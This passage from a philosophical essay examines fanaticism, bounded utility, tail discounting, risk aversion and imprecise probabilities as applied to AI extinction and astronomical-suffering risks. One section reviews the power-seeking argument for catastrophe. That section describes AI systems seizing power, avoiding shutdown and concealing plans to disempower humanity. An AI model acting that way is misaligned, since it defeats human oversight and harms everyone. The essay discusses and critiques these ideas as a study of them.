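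Beckstead and Thomas show that a person can have this problem without maximising expected value. Given any prize, positive fanaticism implies that there is a second prize so good that a 50% chance of it is better than the first for certain. There is also a third prize so good that a 25% chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on without end. A game offering a 50% chance of the second prize, a 25% chance of the third and so on is then better than every prize in it. To avoid this result, a fanatic must deny that one gamble is at least as good as another if its outcome would be at least as good however things turned out, and that principle is even harder to give up.

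Russell uses the St Petersburg game to argue against separability, the principle behind the argument from distant galaxies. Let W be the number of lives one game creates. An extra coin is then tossed to decide the results of two more gambles, X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates 2W − 1. If it lands tails, X creates 2W − 1 lives and Y creates one.

Taken alone, X has a ½ chance of one life, a ¼ chance of three, a ⅛ chance of seven and so on. These are the results of a St Petersburg game minus one life each, so W is better than X, and for the same reason it is better than Y. If we can ignore whatever is the same elsewhere, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y always add up to exactly 2W, so the two pairs produce the same number of lives however the coins land, and neither pair can be better.

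Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument for fanaticism has a similar weakness. It assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Russell shows that anyone who accepts both this principle and the claim that raising the chances of good outcomes makes a gamble better has to reject fanaticism. The argument's premises therefore can't all be true.

Defenders of fanaticism can limit their principles to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, which removes the contradictions and lets the argument from distant galaxies work again. Russell accepts that the limited principles may be true but asks why anyone should believe them once the general versions have failed. He reasons that if facts about distant places are irrelevant, they should be irrelevant to every kind of gamble. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

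The limited principles also matter for extreme suffering because, with a few further assumptions, they imply that at least one form of fanaticism is true, though not which. Russell illustrates this with a formula that gives a world of n happy lives a score of −2⁻ⁿ. An empty world scores −1, a world with one happy life −0.5, and no number of happy lives brings the score above 0. The formula therefore avoids positive fanaticism, since a one-in-a-million chance of any number of happy lives adds less than a millionth to the score, compared with 0.5 for one happy life for certain.

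But if n can be negative, to represent unhappy lives, the score has no lower limit. One unhappy life scores −2, and twenty score about −1.05 million. By this score, one certain unhappy life is better than a one-in-a-million risk of twenty. This is far more cautious than using expected value, which counts the risk as only 0.00002 unhappy lives. Someone who uses this score to avoid gambling on small chances of happiness therefore gives enormous weight to small risks of suffering.

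### Muggers and infinite rewards

Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) is the best-known story against fanaticism. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to use magic powers to give him an enormous number of happy days in return. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more days.

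A commenter on *Summary* asked whether Wilkinson would hand over his wallet to a mugger who promised him an enormous reward. He could refuse and still accept fanaticism. This view implies that for any fixed probability some prize is large enough, but a stranger's promise becomes less believable as it becomes more extravagant. If the probability falls faster than the promised reward grows, no promise is good enough. The story is therefore a bigger problem for someone who picks a tiny probability and keeps it however much the mugger promises. In the negative version, the mugger threatens to create vast suffering, and people who accept only negative fanaticism would be vulnerable to him too.

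Infinite stakes are a harder problem because the prize can't be adjusted to suit the odds. In Pascal's original wager, even a small chance of eternity in heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic must reason the same way. Fanaticism implies that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, that probability of some larger finite good is better than the first good for certain. An infinite good is better still, so the same probability of an infinite good also beats the certain one.

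With slightly stronger assumptions, any increase in the chance of an infinite good, however small, outweighs all finite goods, which then matter only for breaking ties. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could use their resources to build a utopia, but they would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value. They would continue even as success seemed less and less likely, because they could never be certain of failure.

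Aiming at infinite value might not change much in practice today. A civilisation that survives and flourishes is probably best placed to achieve infinite value, if that is possible, so we would have reason to protect it either way. But our reasons would be strange. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the main reason not to smoke might be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to give you infinite value, and the pain of lung cancer would be minor by comparison.

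Infinite stakes also undermine the comparison between happiness and suffering. If a future has a nonzero chance of infinite happiness and a nonzero chance of infinite suffering, its expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The exchange rates and break-even weights used for finite futures don't help, since multiplying an infinite amount of suffering by ten leaves it infinite.

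Someone who finds all this unacceptable may be unable to avoid it if they average over moral theories. Suppose you are 99% confident in a theory on which no future is worth more than 100, and 1% confident in a theory on which value has no limit. If you weigh the two theories by their probabilities, your combined valuation has no limit either, and you have to choose as a fanatic would. Beckstead and Thomas think this may be a reason to doubt that moral uncertainty should be treated like uncertainty about facts.

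### How small the probabilities are for AI

These arguments apply to AI only if the probabilities involved are tiny. The probability of a catastrophe is different from the probability that somebody's action prevents it, and many experts don't regard the first as tiny. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Different groups of researchers answered different versions of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

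| Cause and period in the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median answer for it was twice as high. The researchers' answers evidently depended on the wording, so they are not precise estimates.

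A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave lower figures. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. The median was 3% among experts on AI risk and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Both surveys are now several years old, and AI has advanced quickly since. But even 0.38% is a greater risk than many that governments spend money to reduce, and people can take it seriously without being fanatics.

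The chance that one person's action makes the difference is far smaller. The next table uses Todd's rough estimate ($100 billion per percentage point of extinction risk) and Tarsney's pessimistic one (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per million dollars). It assumes that the effect is proportional to spending and that bed nets save a life for $5,000. The expected lives include only the eight billion people alive now.

| | $10,000 from one donor | $10 billion from a government |
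|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by bed nets | 2 | 2 million |
| Fall in extinction risk, Todd's estimate | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected lives saved, Todd's estimate | 8 | 8 million |
| Fall in extinction risk, Tarsney's estimate | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Expected lives saved, Tarsney's estimate | 0.0000016 | 1.6 |

On Todd's estimate, the donor is gambling on an unusually small probability, but the government isn't. The donor's one-in-a-billion chance is close to the odds at the end of the chain of 2,000 trades. But the prize at the end of that chain was 10²⁰⁰⁰ years of life, while the donor's gamble has a higher expected value than the bed nets even if only people now alive count. On Tarsney's estimate, the donor would have to count future people. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, the donation would save an expected two lives, the same as the bed nets, and only a future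 in space would make it clearly better. The objection to fanaticism is therefore strongest if the effect of the money is close to Tarsney's more pessimistic estimate, but nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

Some decisions about AI carry much larger probabilities. If a company launched a superintelligence that had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the launch would raise the risk of human extinction by up to 20 percentage points. The people who make such decisions can't excuse themselves by saying their influence is negligible.

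Ignoring tiny probabilities has awkward consequences even for small donors. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism can't be satisfied in every case. One difficulty arises when many people face the same choice. Suppose that a million donors each have $100,000, and that each gift lowers extinction risk by one in a hundred million. If every donor considers that too small to matter and buys bed nets instead, together they save 20 million people. Had they all given to reduce the risk, it would have fallen by one percentage point, which is not a tiny probability and would save an expected 80 million people now alive.

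The donors' case also bears on the usual defence of expected value, that gains and losses average out over many gambles. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that a person lives only once and can't make enough gambles for them to average out. Wilkinson replies that in moral decisions the gambles of countless people together determine how well the world goes. This is a good reply if the gambles are independent, as when each donor pays for a different medical trial. But efforts to prevent extinction all affect the same event. A million donors can together turn a tiny change in the odds into a substantial one, but the result still can't average out because humanity will either survive or not.

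Extreme suffering is closer to a true case of fanaticism, because the catastrophe itself may be very improbable. If the risk of extinction from AI is 5%, a donation that lowers it by one in a billion removes one part in 50 million of the risk. Removing the same proportion of a 0.1% risk of astronomical suffering would lower it by 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and removing that proportion of a one-in-100-million risk would lower it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The surveys above didn't ask about s-risks, so these two risks are only illustrations. At 0.1%, a government or a large group of donors could reduce the danger enough that most people would consider it worth paying for. At one in 100 million, even removing the whole risk would have only a one-in-100-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the case for making a large and certain sacrifice to do so would depend on negative fanaticism or something close to it.

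## Other rules for choosing under risk

People who don't want their decisions determined by a one-in-100-million chance can keep their values and probabilities but combine them by a different rule. They can limit how much any outcome counts, ignore small probabilities, or give extra weight to the worst cases.

### A ceiling and a floor

Suppose that a world with n tortured lives gets the score

−100 × n / (n + 10 billion)

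The first billion tortured lives lower the score from 0 to about −9. A total of ten billion lowers it to −50 and ten trillion to −99.9, but no number of victims brings it to −100. After ten trillion, another billion lowers the score by only 0.00001, about 900,000 times less than the first billion did.

If happy lives follow the same formula with a plus sign, a vast flourishing future scores almost 100, extinction 0 and astronomical suffering almost −100. Compared with the flourishing future, astronomical suffering is then twice as great a loss as extinction, whether it has 10²⁰ victims or 10⁴⁰. With a 5% risk of extinction and a 0.1% risk of astronomical suffering, the expected losses are 5 and 0.2. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh suffering against happiness when setting the upper and lower limits. With a lower limit of −4,900 instead of −100, the two expected losses would be equal.

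A limit could apply to value itself, so that additional victims matter less than earlier ones. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) finds this implausible, because each further life of suffering is just as bad as the last. The limit could instead apply only to decisions. The ten-trillionth tortured life is then as bad as the first, but people give it less weight when they choose under risk. Standard decision theory permits this, because it requires people to maximise the expectation of a score called utility but does not specify how steeply that score rises with value.

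Barrett thinks both versions go wrong when the world is already near a limit. He imagines someone who is almost certain that ten billion happy people exist, but who thinks there is a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance that she is the only person. She can choose either an option that adds 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the ten billion exist or one that adds a single life if she is alone. If ten billion lives are close enough to the ceiling, the second option has the higher expected score, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. A similar problem arises near the floor, as with the two coin tosses in the previous section.

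*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) shows that limits can also favour options that are better for no one and worse for some, if the value of an outcome is the sum of people's welfare. Suppose a million people can each have 49 more years of life for certain, or 100 more years if a single coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The coin gives everyone more expected years, 50 instead of 49. But if a total of 50 million years scores half the maximum, the formula gives the certain years 49% of the maximum and the coin 33%.

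Small probabilities can still decide a choice when the utility function is limited. Tarsney points out that someone with such a function may prefer a tiny cut in extinction risk to saving a life, because the life would probably be added to a world that is already very good. To see this in the formula above, suppose the future holds 10¹⁶ happy lives if humanity survives and none if it dies out, and the risk of extinction is 5%. Adding a thousand good lives raises the score by 10⁻¹⁷ if humanity survives and by 10⁻⁵ if it doesn't, so almost all of their expected value comes from the 5% chance of extinction. They are worth as much as lowering the risk by five in a billion. If the world is already safer, a smaller cut in risk is enough to outweigh them. With a 0.01% risk of extinction, the thousand lives would be worth as much as lowering it by one in 100 billion.

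### Leaving out small probabilities

Another old idea is that we may ignore possibilities that are improbable enough. Tarsney traces it to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended it.

Which risks fall below the threshold depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose we ignore every outcome with a probability below one in a million, and there is a one-in-a-thousand risk of astronomical suffering. We can divide that risk into ten thousand scenarios, according to which AI system causes the suffering and the day it begins. If the scenarios are equally likely, each has a probability of one in ten million, so we ignore them all, and with them a serious risk, only because we described it in more detail. If we describe possible futures in enough detail, every one of them falls below the threshold.

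Tail discounting avoids this problem. We order the possible outcomes from worst to best, cut the same probability off each end, and take the expected value of what remains. Splitting an outcome into several less probable ones no longer affects the result, but the result can depend heavily on how much we cut. In the next table, a flourishing future is worth 100 and has a probability of 94.9%, extinction is worth 0 and has a probability of 5%, and astronomical suffering is worth −1,000,000 and has a probability of 0.1%.

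| Probability cut off each end | Expected value of the rest |
|---|---|
| None | −905 |
| 0.05% | −406 |
| 0.1% | 95 |
| 1% | 96 |

The future looks far worse than extinction with a cut of 0.05% but very good with a cut of 0.1%, and nobody has a good argument for choosing one number over the other. If the cut is 0.1% or more, the suffering counts as no worse than extinction, so removing the whole risk of suffering is worth exactly as much as reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

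Yet someone who uses tail discounting will still care about tiny changes in the risk of extinction, because a 5% risk is too large to fall within the discounted tail. In a parallel case from Barrett, a research project has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives, and the alternative is a charity that will certainly save a thousand people. A tail discounter chooses the charity, but would choose the research if there were also a separate 1% chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist anyway.

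Barrett is therefore most attracted to a rule that applies the probability threshold to the difference an action makes. For each way the world might be, we subtract what would have happened anyway, then ignore very small chances of making an enormous difference. A donor whose gift lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion will almost certainly change nothing, so under this rule, with a strict enough threshold, she should buy bed nets instead.

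This rule fits ordinary intuitions better, but it cannot avoid the problem of the million donors from the previous section. The same problem arises for people who create risks. Suppose ten thousand teams are each considering an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a catastrophic AI system, and they all ignore chances below one in 100,000. Every team goes ahead, and the chance that at least one experiment ends in catastrophe is about 1%.

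Kosonen calls such cases each-we dilemmas and discusses whether people should consider the difference they make collectively. The teams would then see a risk of 1% and stop. But the result depends on who belongs to the group. A group of five teams creates a risk of five in a million, still below the threshold. If the group includes everyone who will ever face a similar choice, very few risks stay below the threshold.

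Tarsney mentions that if history is sensitive enough to small changes, every choice we make may have a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. This would be even more awkward for Barrett's rule, because neither chance would be small enough to ignore.

People who ignore small probabilities may also make choices that conflict over time. Kosonen studies money pumps, which are series of choices that together leave someone with a sure loss. For example, suppose a donor ignores probabilities below 1% and has a 40% chance of receiving a grant to give away. If she gets it, she can either save one life for certain or take a 2% chance of saving a thousand. She will take the gamble, since 2% is above her threshold. But today the chance of saving the thousand is only 0.4 × 2% = 0.8%, which she ignores. She therefore prefers that her later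 self save the one life, and she pays a fee today to make the gamble unavailable. She could have had the same result without the fee by choosing to save the one life when the time came.

She can avoid the fee by making a plan and sticking to it. But then, once she has the grant, she turns down a 2% chance of saving a thousand people only because that chance used to be smaller.

### Extra weight for the worst cases

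The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rule for people who care more about what happens if things go badly. The rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each step up to the next better outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability p of doing at least that well. If the weight is p itself, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use p², which makes a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 0 worth 25 instead of 50. Squaring the probabilities gives the expected value of the worse of two independent draws.

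This can change whether survival is good. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 99% chance of a future worth 100 and a 1% chance of terrible suffering. The table shows how bad the suffering would have to be for extinction, worth 0, to be as good as survival.

| Weight on doing at least as well as an outcome | Value of the suffering at which survival and extinction are equally good |
|---|---|
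| p (ordinary expected value) | −9,900 |
| p² | −4,925 |
| p¹⁰ | −946 |

If the suffering is worth −5,000, survival has an expected value of 49, but someone who squares the probabilities values it at about −1.5 and would consider painless extinction slightly better. This person may still give happiness and suffering equal weight when both are certain. Risk aversion can therefore lead to the same conclusion as a high exchange rate, and it is hard to tell from a person's choices which of the two explains them.

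The comparison between the two disasters changes less, because both weights roughly double. In the example with a 5% risk of extinction and a 0.1% risk of astronomical suffering, squaring the probabilities raises the weight on extinction to about 9.7% and the weight on suffering to about 0.2%. Risk aversion matters much more when we compare chances of disaster with chances of great success. A one-in-a-billion risk of the worst outcome gets a weight of about two in a billion, while a one-in-a-billion chance of the best outcome gets a weight of one in a billion billion. Even that tiny weight doesn't rule out fanaticism, because a good enough outcome can make up for it.

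Like the donor, risk-averse people can make plans that they later want to change, and their caution can lead to much worse results over time. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always maximising expected value once they consider the whole series of decisions ahead of them. For example, someone who squares the probabilities would rather save one life for certain than take a 50% chance of saving three. But if she faces a hundred such choices, she would prefer to take every gamble, because that saves 150 people on average, with less than one chance in 2,000 of saving fewer than the 100 she could have saved for certain.

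This argument is strong when a charity funds many separate projects, but much weaker for decisions about human extinction, where the results can't average out.

### Why nobody can avoid small probabilities entirely

Tarsney proves that a rule leads to circular preferences if it never lets a small change in probability outweigh a large enough sure improvement, whatever is at stake. A table with three equally likely states of the world shows how. For simplicity, suppose a person always prefers one more unit of improvement in every state, such as a million lives saved, to any gain in just one state.

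| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one change | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two changes | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three changes | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change adds one unit in every state and then takes four units away in one of them. The person welcomes every change, because she considers a one-in-three chance of that loss too small to outweigh a sure unit. She starts with four units for certain and, after three changes, has three for certain.

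A threshold of one in three is absurdly high, but a threshold of one in a billion leads to the same circle after a billion changes. Tarsney grants that such a long circle would make the person hard to exploit. He still considers it a very serious problem, and it is hard to disagree, since the person must either deny that four units are better than three or accept circular preferences. People who use tail discounting or limited utilities avoid the circle only because they sometimes let a tiny change in probability outweigh a large sure benefit.

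Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that rationality rules out only the most extreme attitudes to such choices, a view he calls permissivism. It allows people to put limits on utility wherever they like and to have gaps in their preferences. Someone with a gap might have no preference between saving a thousand people and lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion. She doesn't find them equally good, because she would still have no preference if she could save one extra person. To avoid money pumps, she only has to make sure that her plans never leave her with something clearly worse than she could have had from the start.

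A drawback of permissivism is that it offers little guidance. Two people could agree on the probability of every outcome and on how bad each would be, and under permissivism neither would be irrational if one devoted her life to preventing astronomical suffering and the other ignored it.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Tarsney thinks we have less freedom in practice, because almost all decision theorists accept the modest principle that it is irrational to choose a stochastically dominated option. An option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. Buchak's rule and the usual forms of limited utility and tail discounting all satisfy this principle.

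*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) considers a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. Taken alone, the gamble doesn't dominate doing nothing, which gives a better chance of avoiding any loss. But people who care about the total value in the world are very uncertain about everything they can't affect, such as how well past people and animals lived.

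Suppose we are so uncertain about this background value that, near some level we care about, it has a 0.1% chance of falling in any given band one life wide. The gamble raises the total past that level if it succeeds and the background falls short by no more than two lives, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2% = 0.1%. It drops the total below the level if it fails and the background was above it by less than one life, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.05%. The gamble therefore improves our chance of reaching the level. If the same is true at every level, the gamble dominates doing nothing, and even a cautious person should take it.

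The argument works even with little uncertainty about the background value, as long as the probabilities do not fall off too quickly towards the extremes. In one of Tarsney's examples, we are 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of our best guess. An action has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 25.2%, so caution could change the decision only if p is between those two figures.

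A small chance of an astronomical gain needs much more background uncertainty to dominate a sure gain. Tarsney's rough rule is that it dominates if its probability is greater than the sure gain divided by the spread of the background value, which is the width of the range that contains the middle half of the possibilities. He argues that uncertainty about past human lives alone creates a spread of billions of lives, and that including animals makes it far larger.

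The next table applies this rule to the donor with $10,000, who can save two lives with bed nets. The extinction figures use Todd's estimate and a newer, more conservative one by Tarsney, in which $250 billion lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. The suffering figures assume that the donation cuts the risk of extreme suffering by the same proportion as it cuts a 5% extinction risk on Todd's estimate.

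| Alternative to saving two lives | Change in probability | Spread of a billion lives | Spread of a trillion lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower extinction risk, Todd's estimate | 10⁻⁹ | Free to choose | Long shot dominates |
| Lower a 0.1% risk of astronomical suffering | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Free to choose | Long shot dominates |
| Lower extinction risk, Tarsney's conservative estimate | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | Free to choose | Free to choose |
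| Lower a one-in-100-million risk of astronomical suffering | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Free to choose | Free to choose |

If survival has only a 1% chance of leading to an astronomically good future, the probability in the top row falls to 10⁻¹¹, which is still enough when the spread is a trillion lives. Tarsney thinks that giving money to reduce existential risk probably passes the test, partly because even a small chance that Todd's estimate is right raises the probability considerably. More extreme demands fail the test, such as avoiding restaurants in case you are carrying an unknown germ that could wipe out humanity. The chance of that is so small that a permissivist can still go.

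The argument is much less useful for choosing between preventing extinction and preventing extreme suffering. Preventing extinction gives a better chance of a very good total, while preventing suffering gives a better chance of avoiding a very bad one. When the stakes are 10¹⁶ lives or more, a spread of a trillion lives is far too small to make either option dominate the other. Someone could therefore be required to prefer both options to bed nets but still be free to choose either one.

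The argument also assumes that the background is independent of what our actions achieve, which may be false for AI. For instance, if we are unsure whether digital minds can feel, we are unsure both how much value exists elsewhere in the universe and how much a future full of such minds would contain. People who don't care about total value, such as those with a person-affecting view, have no reason to count the background.

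Barrett is less concerned than Tarsney and thinks we needn't worry much about tiny probabilities of enormous value. He considers it common sense to reject fanaticism, and thinks only extremely strong arguments should change our minds. He accepts that people who reject fanaticism can't plausibly avoid every inconsistency that philosophers have found in their views, but replies that fanatics face nearly identical problems.

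That reply is fair when the problem comes from something like the St Petersburg game, which causes difficulties for everybody. It doesn't answer the argument from background uncertainty, which involves no such game. Barrett's preferred rule depends only on the difference an action makes, so background uncertainty doesn't affect it. If that uncertainty has a spread of a trillion lives and the threshold is one in a million, the donor who follows the rule will still buy bed nets, even if lowering the risk of extinction would give a better chance of reaching every level of total value. To defend the donor's choice, Barrett would have to say that it can be rational to pick a dominated option, or that the donor's decision should depend on the good she does herself and not on how well the world goes.

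## Probabilities that cannot be pinned down

All these ways of choosing under risk need probabilities, but nobody has measured the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or cause astronomical suffering. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate of extinction risk among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such numbers.

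### No cases to count and no theory to test

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried counting extinct animal species, past economic revolutions and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

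A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and on how people govern them, and no tested theory covers either.

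That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that we can use forecasters' records to decide whose judgement to trust here. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could expect to tell from their scores which was better.

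That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions, few of them about rare events. A test targeted at rare events would be much quicker. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of a thousand unrelated events whose true chances are one in a million, she expects about ten to happen, but almost certainly none will. The harder problem is that skill at predicting floods or bank failures may not carry over to AI.

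Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules can also push estimates up. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%. But expected-value calculations use this average, so reporting it doesn't distort them.

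Their main concern is legitimacy. A government that forbids a company to release a model openly owes the public an explanation, and "some experts guessed 5%" is a poor one. They want policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the danger. One reader replied that this claim is also an uncertain judgement about existential risk, and that a policy should also work well if the risk is high.

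### What the numbers are good for

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, using words like "negligible" or "very unlikely" that readers understand in very different ways. Numbers can also show when someone's beliefs conflict. In one of her examples, a person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack. The person also thinks such an attack is 1% likely. Those figures can't all be right, since a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes today's risk at least one in 100,000. Hickman doesn't mention this conflict, but it supports her case, because it couldn't have been found if the person had only said "very unlikely".

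Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, also cites its record on the war in Ukraine. Its forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and raised it to 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators still ruled it out. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that forecasters can do well without a clear set of past cases, though countries have invaded their neighbours many times and this question was settled within weeks.

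Even a reliable probability of catastrophe wouldn't be enough for a government to decide what to do. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers compared AI with asteroids, where we can estimate the risk if nobody acts and then how much a deflection mission would lower it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so it is hard to estimate how much a policy would lower the risk.

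The disagreement seems to be mostly about predictions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk that guests had expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, though guests on one podcast are a narrow sample. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether we could recover from its failures. Evidence could in principle settle such disputes, but no one can say the same about how to weigh happiness against suffering. Some of the evidence about whether we could recover from a failure may not be available until one happens.

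### A leading argument for catastrophe

There are no past cases of an AI catastrophe, so people who expect one rely on arguments about how advanced systems would behave. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one of the most influential of these arguments. According to this argument, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so AI systems with many different goals would seek power, and some would take enough of it to disempower humanity permanently.

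Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that catastrophe follows from this. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would care so little about the harm that they would disempower everyone. Slightly wrong goals, such as overvaluing green tea a little, don't make an AI dangerous.

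Defenders point to systems that learned the wrong goal in training. One program, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple program, while language models understand a great deal about what people want. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer is a poor guide to what a more capable system would do when acting by itself. Thorstad also notes that a system planning to disempower us would be unlikely to say so.

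Thorstad is more convincing about a mathematical version of the argument, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified form of it, an AI can end up in any of five states, one of which is being shut down. If we shuffle the rewards among the states at random, shutdown has the highest reward only one time in five, so the AI does better by staying on under most possible goals. He suggests replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can never leave. With a hundred of these and four other states, the same shuffling gives a harmless state the highest reward 96% of the time. If we can't predict a real AI's goals from that result, we can't predict them from the first one either. Developers don't pick goals at random, so we need to know which goals training produces.

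Thorstad writes that if AI is not the leading existential risk that many longtermists take it to be, their case is weaker, and poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. How much weaker depends on how much risk remains if the argument for AI risk fails. Someone who is 90% sure that it fails, and who puts the risk at 10% if it succeeds and 0.1% if it doesn't, would still put the overall risk at about 1.1%. Thorstad's objections also address only AI systems that take power for themselves, not the danger that cruel or indifferent people will use obedient AI to make their rule permanent.

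### Reasons on both sides

Even if we knew how likely each catastrophe was, we might not know whether a particular act would make things better overall. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman described a bandit who spares a pregnant woman in ancient Germany. Two thousand years later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. If only consequences matter, sparing her was a disaster, and the bandit had no way of knowing. Lenman argued that we also can't know the overall consequences of almost anything we do.

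Greaves replied in 2016 that many such cases are harmless. Helping a stranger across the road could lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so could walking past, and we have no more reason to expect one than the other. These possibilities cancel out, so we can decide based on the benefit to the stranger. She was more worried about cases in which we have reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no way to weigh them. Saving children's lives, for instance, may change population growth, with some effects that look good and others that look bad. This more troubling kind of cluelessness seems common in work on AI.

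### A range instead of a number

Someone who cannot pin down a probability may feel that any single number would be made up. They can instead use an imprecise probability, which is a range, such as 1% to 10%, or more generally a set of probability distributions that all fit the evidence. An act then has a separate expected value for each distribution in the set.

Suppose an act lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the future that extinction would destroy is worth 1, this reduction is worth 0.01. The act also changes the risk of astronomical suffering, which has a value of −10 on the same scale, because a surviving civilisation could cause such suffering and because the work may have side effects. From our evidence, we can tell only that this change in risk lies between −0.1 and +0.2 percentage points.

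| Change in s-risk (percentage points) | Value of lower extinction risk | Value of the change in s-risk | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| 0 | +0.01 | 0 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| +0.2 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The net value runs from +0.02 to −0.01, so we can't say whether the act does good or harm in expectation. This conclusion depends on the exchange rate. If an outcome of astronomical suffering counted as a loss of less than 5, the act would be worthwhile across the whole range, and the uncertainty about s-risk wouldn't change the conclusion.

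The maximality rule forbids an act only if some alternative is better on every probability in the range. Here it permits either acting or doing nothing. Suppose a safeguard lowers s-risk by a further 0.01 points, whatever the true figure is. The improved act is then better than the original by 0.001 on every probability, so the rule forbids the original. It still permits doing nothing, because the improved act's value runs from +0.021 to −0.009.

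Mogensen (2021), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that many of the priorities effective altruists recommend are hard to reconcile with this rule, given how little we know about indirect effects. He concludes that no compelling decision theory supports those priorities while taking both the long term and the depth of our uncertainty seriously. Awkwardly, the rule gives no verdict if 999 of the thousand probability distributions that fit the evidence favour an act and one does not.

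### Outcomes nobody has thought of

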